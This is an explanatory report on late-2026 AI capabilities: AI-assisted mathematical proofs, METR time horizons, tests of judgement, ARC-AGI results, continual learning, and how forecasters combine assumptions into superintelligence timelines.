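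Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines by 25 November. Explaining the proof so that people can follow it is a more open-ended task, and it is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove.

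Alpöge guided the work closely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In August, an Anthropic employee had simply challenged Claude to prove the hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge's guidance probably made a difference, though Anthropic's models may also have improved between August and November.

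It is too early to say how original the ideas are. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Another number theorist says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like a new connection. Finding such a connection across so much material would still be impressive.

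Claude needed much less help with VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that no efficient combination of additions and multiplications can produce a formula called the permanent. The permanent is similar to the determinant. For a table with *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On larger tables, both formulas add up products that take one number from each row and column, but only the determinant gives some of them minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but even the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026).

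An internal version of Claude found a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI released its own AI-written proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, and Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. This is better evidence of originality than the Riemann proof because no expert seems to have steered Claude towards the answer, although someone else had posed the question and it had been famous for 47 years.

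AI depended more visibly on earlier human work in OpenAI's October proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the research the proof builds on. The proof settles half of a famous prize problem, but the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

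*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on more ordinary research work in physics, using 50 unpublished calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. This shows great skill at calculation, but it is weak evidence about originality because physicists had already defined each problem precisely. Several of Astra's answers initially counted as wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Using those solutions in training would have penalised the model for correct answers.

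People chose the question in each of these cases, and the answer was either right or wrong. But a long proof also involves many decisions that no checker can assess at the time, such as which idea to pursue and when to give up on it. Mathematicians would say these decisions take taste. AI has evidently learned some of that taste from problems where only the final answer was rewarded, which is a good reason to expect some carry-over. The carry-over may not extend far beyond mathematics, though, because a bad choice in a proof usually causes visible trouble fairly soon. Williams thinks we could end up with models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

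### How METR measures time horizons

Famous proofs are exceptional cases, so forecasters rely more on METR's time horizons, which cover many tasks of different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. A task's length is the average time of the successful human attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.

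Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for 12 hours, or that it takes 12 hours to do anything. The hours are human hours.

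METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates to find the doubling time. Its old estimate was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the companies' computing budgets that it could no longer expand as quickly.

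The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR timed unusually fast or slow people throughout, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that error would move the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The error would be more serious if METR used stronger experts for the longer tasks, because those tasks would then look too short and AI would be improving faster than the trend suggests.

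The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the early growth in horizons, but not the growth in 2026, when the best models were already well past 30 minutes.

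### METR's November update

By early 2026 the test was almost too easy to measure the best models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model solves almost everything, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures among the longest tasks. Cotra gives this as a reason why the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is so wide. She adds that there are few long tasks, and that METR more often has to guess how long they would take people.

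Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the work of writing the tasks. The models might also have improved again by the time METR had the results.

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models remain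 weaker at work that takes judgement than at programming.

One of the new tasks asked models to design new tests of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model that can't score arguments well would also make a poor grader for training a model to write them. Results on these tasks are harder to interpret than a time horizon, because there is no automatic check and METR's researchers have to decide what counts as useful.

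### Tests of judgement

Other tests of judgement support the same conclusion, but they are small. On the *TASTE* test, the best model agreed with experts about safety research proposals 60% of the time, but the test used only 92 pairs of proposals. Wang (2026) reran it in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The newer models did no better than about chance, and Astra scored below chance.

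With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the original 60% was barely distinguishable from guessing. The drop to chance could be luck, so it doesn't show that models are losing their judgement. But a large improvement between August and November would probably have shown up, and none did, even though AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics during those months. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than the experts could lose marks for it, but this seems implausible for a model that scores no better than chance.

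In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out whole research projects on two unpublished questions, including all the engineering. The original authors rejected both results. Two projects are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be overly critical of someone else's work on their question. The study is still useful because the agents could clearly run the experiments, so their weakness was in research rather than programming. It dates from July, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

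*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, tests judgement in programming, the field where AI has had the most practice. A code change can pass every test and still be unwelcome because it is hard to read, does more than anyone asked for, or will cause trouble later. Cognition therefore grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers reject many human contributions too, so people wouldn't get a perfect score either. Still, a model that can prove open conjectures fails about half the time to write code that a maintainer would accept.

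The main evidence on the other side is *TasteVal*, where Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Those experiments gave quick numerical feedback, unlike a choice between two research proposals.

### A lag that closes, or a gap that persists

On an optimistic reading, open-ended skill improves as checkable skill does, but a year or two later. Models get better at nearly everything with each generation, and companies have only recently begun to buy large numbers of realistic practice tasks. That lag would fit the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark estimates and real work at OpenAI. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, both on benchmarks and in real work, AI will handle real tasks eight times as long by the end of 2027.

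On the other reading, the gap persists because training rewards improve models at whatever companies can score, while their other skills improve slowly as a side effect. If the real-work horizon doubles only once a year while the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, the gap grows from 33-fold to 132-fold in a year. The table gives rough predictions for December 2027.

| Measure | Latest result | If the lag is closing | If the gap persists |
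|---|---|---|---|
| Length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 1/33 of the benchmark estimate at OpenAI | About eight times today's length | About twice today's length |
| Agreement with experts on *TASTE* | 60% at best, and about chance in November | Close to the human 77% | Still below about 65% |
| AI-designed tests that METR finds useful | None | A fair number | Few or none |

The evidence so far slightly favours a persistent gap. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew slowly between June and October, and Kapoor and colleagues see the gap widening. But one company's figures over four months and a 92-question test can't establish a trend.

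The answer may also differ between fields. Much of AI research consists of experiments with measurable results, so companies can train models on large parts of it and leave people to choose the projects. They can train models on much less of the work in diplomacy or management. That difference would strengthen the case for early automation of AI research, but make it less likely that top-expert ability in every other field follows within months.

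Scores on *FrontierCode 2.0* will probably rise whether or not skill carries over to open-ended tasks, because companies can train models to meet a standard once someone has found a way to score it. A better test would be whether models whose scores rise also get better at choosing research proposals, which takes judgement that programming practice doesn't directly reward.

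## Tests of the abilities neural networks are said to lack

Critics of deep learning say neural networks are bad at, or incapable of, learning a new rule from a few examples, retaining what they learn while in use, learning from as little data as people need, and understanding the physical world. These claims are easier to check than claims about judgement, because researchers can build a test for each ability and track models' scores. But a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability, or pass because its developers trained it on very similar problems.

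### A limit that was partly in the test

The best-known example of a misleading failure is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

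Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credited Claude as a co-author. He correctly pointed out that another of the puzzles, about getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat, had no solution at the larger sizes, where Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers didn't fit within the models' output limit, but the models had started failing at sizes that fitted easily. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

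Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could answer a few moves at a time. The models of 2025 did tend to lose their place in a long mechanical procedure, but this weakness was easy to get round. That November, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, reported a solution to the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. They used a separate model call for each move and chose the answer by a vote among repeated calls.

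### Learning a new rule from a few examples

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid. Puzzles in the second version often combine several rules. The third version consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player must work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning.

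| Version | Early AI score | Best score by late 2026 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% | About 64% on average |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Single digits | 95.8% | About 60% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26% | 100%, or 81.2% under stricter conditions | 100% by definition |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the early score for the games in *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026) and most of the late scores in *Results*.

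The human scores aren't comparable with one another. The first is an average from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested ordinary people on the public evaluation puzzles. For the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level from 0% to 115%, depending on how the number of actions the AI takes compares with a human baseline. That baseline is the median among only the people who completed the level, so an average person would score well below 100%.

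The cost of solving these puzzles has fallen sharply. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $2,680, or about $27 each, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. On the harder second version, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. This year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used four fairly modest chips for twelve hours, or about twelve minutes of one chip's time for each of 240 puzzles.

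The games are still expensive for AI to play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a run scoring 99.9% cost about $19,000. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

More surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra needed little practice. In one run it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected AI to need far more experimentation than people even after it learned to win, and ARC Prize acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models. Patel has proposed judging AI by how fast it masters a game it has never seen. The best AI is now faster than people, at least on small puzzle games, when measured by the number of actions rather than by cost in dollars. A commercial video game, with fast movement and dozens of hours of play, would be a much harder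 test.

### Model, software or practice?

Much of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from how the test handled memory. Under the standard conditions, a model loses its reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that let it retain its reasoning and compress its older context when space ran out. The model itself was unchanged, but it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

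Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

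The models themselves also improved greatly. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7%, and Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Special software has mostly provided a lead of several months. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 15 points above the previous best, by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. By July, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on the foundation's leaderboard.

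It is harder to say how much came from practice aimed at the test. The o3 model that scored so well in 2024 had trained on most of the public practice puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a newer model that correctly named the colours in the puzzles even though its prompt contained only numbers, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. The final test puzzles are secret, so a model can't memorize the answers, but a company could generate any number of similar puzzles to train on.

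Specialised systems also do surprisingly well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that searches for short rules and contains no neural network. Combining it with the best neural entry from 2025 gave 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. This partly supports Marcus's view that networks benefit from symbolic tools, although language models that write their own programs have since done far better.

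The tests show that neural networks can learn a new rule from a few examples, but not whether they can do so in messier situations. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and it doesn't regard Astra as AGI. The next version of its benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

### Learning that lasts

Sutton wants models to keep learning after release, which is hard because ordinary networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler linear model. Resetting a tiny fraction of its least-used units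 at each step prevented the decline.

Forgetting is a separate problem, and it can be severe in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts by ordinary training, and its score on general-knowledge questions dropped by 89%. When they instead used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily, it learned the facts just as well and its score dropped by only 11%. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that reinforcement learning damages old skills less than training on examples from another source, because the model trains on answers it was already fairly likely to give.

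These are promising results on small problems. Keeping a leading model up to date through years of varied work is much harder, and an 11% loss would be unacceptable if it happened with every update.

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and rely on long contexts and written notes. Frieder did this in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. His agents tried short sequences of moves, then saved files they could read later, containing the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out and any useful scripts. Without any training on the test games, the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. According to Faisal, the winner of this year's paper prize gave a model the complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

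Notes are a usable but imperfect substitute over a few hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning, so its notes must have left out a lot that mattered. Fable 5.2 scored higher under the same conditions, which suggests that better note-taking may close that gap.

None of this is much evidence of how an AI would do in a job that lasts six months. Notes are good for storing facts, such as which supplier is unreliable, but probably much worse for storing skill. A convincing test would be to give an AI the same varied job for months, far longer than the ARC games last, and measure whether it improves as much as a new employee would.

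### How much data learning takes

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. If a teenager has heard 100 million words and a model has trained on 30 trillion, the ratio is 300,000 to one.

A network can evidently learn how a language works from much less text, roughly as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for language models trained on at most 100 million words, began in 2023. On the contest's own tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic comprehension, the first year's winning designs beat models trained on trillions of words. The rest of those trillions mainly supply knowledge and skill, including a knowledge of law and chemistry far beyond any child's.

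The comparison also depends on what counts as training data. LeCun has often argued that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with optic nerves carrying about two megabytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. On this view, children aren't especially efficient, and text is just a narrow source. But blind children also learn to talk and reason well, so all that visual data can't be essential. Others count evolution as a kind of pretraining. Evolution may have supplied very good learning biases, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to store much detailed knowledge.

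Some researchers have tested how well small networks trained from scratch can do. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on only about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another such model, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Both scored far below the large pretrained models.

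For forecasting, the amount of data a model needs to learn a new skill matters more than the amount it needs to begin with, because developers pay for pretraining once and can copy the result. GPT-6 Astra needed few actions, which suggests that a pretrained model can sometimes learn a new skill as quickly as a person. It had presumably trained on an enormous number of games and puzzles first, but the adults it beat had decades of experience too. Skills that resemble nothing in the training data are a harder case, and there is little evidence either way on whether models can learn them as quickly.

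### Predicting and seeing the physical world

LeCun thinks networks should predict a simplified description of the world instead of every pixel. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They showed networks pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a video of an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured which video the network predicted worse. On one set of tests, a network of LeCun's type predicted the impossible video worse 98% of the time. Networks that predicted pixels scored close to chance, and so did language models that could process video.

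That was a clear success for LeCun's approach, but it didn't carry over to harder scenes. A few months later another Meta group published *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a similar test with more varied and realistic scenes. Most models scored around 50%, which is chance, while people were nearly perfect.

Meta also tried the approach on robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing the one that brought the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up an object and placed it somewhere else in 65–80% of attempts. Learning to control an arm from 62 hours of robot recordings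 is impressive, but this was a short task on a tidy table, much simpler than the driving that LeCun's teenager learns.

The newest tests in this area concern perception more than prediction. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short image questions that ordinary people find easy, such as counting things and following lines, and finds consistent weaknesses in current models. Poor perception may also explain some failures that look like bad planning. ARC-AGI-3 presents each game as a grid of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the hard part is working out which numbers form objects. Its agent cleared 143 of 183 public levels, and on those it typically used 23% fewer actions than people. In a second run the agent also received a briefing and a map of the scene, but its average score rose only from 59.4% to 63.5%, so perception is probably not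 the whole explanation.

### Reliability on simple tasks

A model that proves famous conjectures can still miscount the mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make such mistakes. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. The questions were selected from those that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and models answer them without tools.

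The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family of four questions on the stricter measure, a model has to answer each question correctly four times, with no mistakes in 16 answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If Astra's errors were random, 97.8% accuracy per answer would give it only a 70% chance of getting 16 in a row. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half the shortfall to questions a model always failed and half to inconsistency between tries. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer could remove much of the inconsistency but would not help with the questions a model always fails.

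Misperceived images accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning barely helped with these. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. People can look more closely when they aren't sure what a picture shows, but the models had no tool for zooming in, so they may do better in practice.

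People aren't perfectly reliable either. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question four times, so nobody knows how people would do on the strict measure. People and models also make different mistakes. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were worst at mathematical and algorithmic questions and best at vision, while the reverse was true for models. This makes the models' errors look more foolish than they are, but workplaces may also miss those errors because their procedures are meant to catch human ones.

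The visual gap is shrinking fast. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 30.5% on the strict measure in vision. Fable 5.2 scored 62.4% in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

### Which gaps have closed

| Claimed gap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning a new rule from a few examples | Closed for small puzzles and games with definite rules |
| Following a long procedure without error | Closed if the model can use tools or divide the work |
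| Answering simple questions reliably | Narrowed, and the best models beat individual people on a single try |
| Seeing accurately | Narrowed quickly, but still the main source of simple errors |
| Learning from little data | Narrowed for models that are already trained, but not for training from scratch |
| Learning that lasts | Open, with notes as a partial substitute |
| Predicting and acting in the physical world | Open outside fairly simple settings |

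AI has taken less time to do well on each successive ARC test. The first took about five years, until o3, the second a little over a year, and the third about five months. This pace is a poor guide to how soon the remaining gaps will close, because a computer can instantly check the answer to any ARC puzzle, while finding out whether an AI has learned from six months in a job takes six months.

The open gaps in lasting learning and physical skill bear most directly on claims about superintelligence itself. They matter much less for the claim that AI systems built with current methods can discover the methods that replace them, because AI research consists largely of short experiments.

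## How the assumptions combine into a date

A forecaster has to combine assumptions about chips, feedback and the carry-over of skill to predict a date. Moderate uncertainty about each one produces a very wide range of years, so people who agree about most of the evidence can publish dates a decade apart.

### Dividing the distance by the speed

The simplest way to estimate the wait is to divide the progress still needed by the progress made each year, measuring both in tenfold gains in effective compute. Suppose superintelligence needs three to nine more of these gains, and each year brings between 0.5 and 1.5. (Genewein and colleagues estimate growth of about tenfold a year, which is one gain per year.) The shortest wait is then 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 years, and the longest is 9 ÷ 0.5, or 18 years. Counting from December 2026, superintelligence could arrive at any time from 2028 to 2044.

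The middle of that range is more likely than the ends, because an extreme date requires both numbers to be extreme. If the two numbers are independent and every value within each range is equally likely, the median wait is 6 years, with a 10% chance of less than 3.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 10.8. The late side is longer, even though neither guess was lopsided, because dividing by a small rate of progress gives a long wait. Slow progress alone therefore produces part of the long tail in most forecasts.

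The rate of progress also won't stay constant. Suppose someone is sure that six more gains are needed and that one now arrives each year. If spending levels off after two years and the rate halves, the total wait is ten years. If AI takes over research after two years and the rate doubles, the wait is four years.

Researchers can estimate the speed of progress from past data. The remaining distance to superintelligence is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what a system that doesn't exist yet would need. Most of the ingenuity in forecasting models goes into guessing that distance.

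### Multiplying the steps

Another method breaks the forecast into steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, superintelligence by 2030 might require that AI automates AI research by 2028, that the resulting speed-up compounds, and that AI's skill carries over quickly to open-ended work.

| Forecaster | AI research automated | Speed-up compounds, if so | Skill carries over, if both | All three |
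|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% |
| Optimist | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% |

The optimist and the sceptic differ by 40 percentage points on each step, a substantial but not outlandish disagreement, yet their final answers differ by a factor of eight.

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and people find it hard to estimate them this way. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance for each step, or hard, with a 30% chance for each. Each step considered alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 22%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance of all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, or 38%. If AI does automate AI research by 2028, that is evidence that progress is easy, so the estimates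 for later steps should rise.

The method also ignores other routes to superintelligence by 2030. Even if the speed-up fails, a company might find a much better learning method, or scaling might work better than expected. If these routes have a 15% chance of succeeding when the main one fails, the middle forecaster's probability rises from 21% to 33%.

Critics can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps, because ten steps at 90% each multiply to only about 35%. Leaving out a step that matters, such as the one from research skill to expertise in every other field, lets enthusiasts make an outcome look too likely.

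### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to *train* a network that could do what a brain does. Earlier forecasters, including Hans Moravec, had asked when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Cotra's report used several comparisons with biology, called *biological anchors*, because nobody knew which was right. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (about 10¹⁵ a second for about 10⁹ seconds). The highest was an estimate for the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to anchors in between, based on training a network of roughly the brain's size.

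She then projected how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution would become feasible once a company could afford the training run. Her median estimate for when this would happen was about 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model sets the requirement the same way but adds feedback. It divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually. The user has to guess how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate the first 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and the remaining gap closes sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project gives 2050 and 2040 for the same two models.

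Both dates now look late. When John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, the assumptions about spending and chip prices held up well. The large error was in how fast algorithms would become more efficient. Cotra, relying mainly on a study of one image-recognition network, had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, whereas the later estimate was 200%, or a tripling. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while an annual tripling multiplies it by 243. That is a difference of about 65 times, or nearly two of the tenfold gains in the first calculation.

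With newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs. Cotra now relies on direct evidence of acceleration. In November she wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result depends on the assumption of compounding, so it doesn't replace her old median.

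### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model uses the performance of existing AI, instead of the brain, to estimate how much further AI has to go. It simulates a leading AI company, whose effective compute grows as it buys chips and improves its algorithms. In most simulations, more of the progress comes from software than from chips.

**The automated coder.** The user first decides how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The original method extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach a length that seems sufficient, but nobody knows what that length is. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those lengths are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at one doubling every four months.

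The shape of the trend matters just as much. The forecasters prefer a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the last. They argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. When Kokotajlo used an ordinary exponential and kept his other inputs the same, his median for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Even the exponential gave 2030 with a four-month doubling time.

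Because of these problems, the forecasters added two alternatives in August. One fits the relationship between AI's measured ability and the leading company's revenue, then asks how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. The other, which they prefer, uses labour uplift in coding. A simplified version appears in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so it assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

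months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows in the table change one input at a time.

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
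|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Required uplift 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

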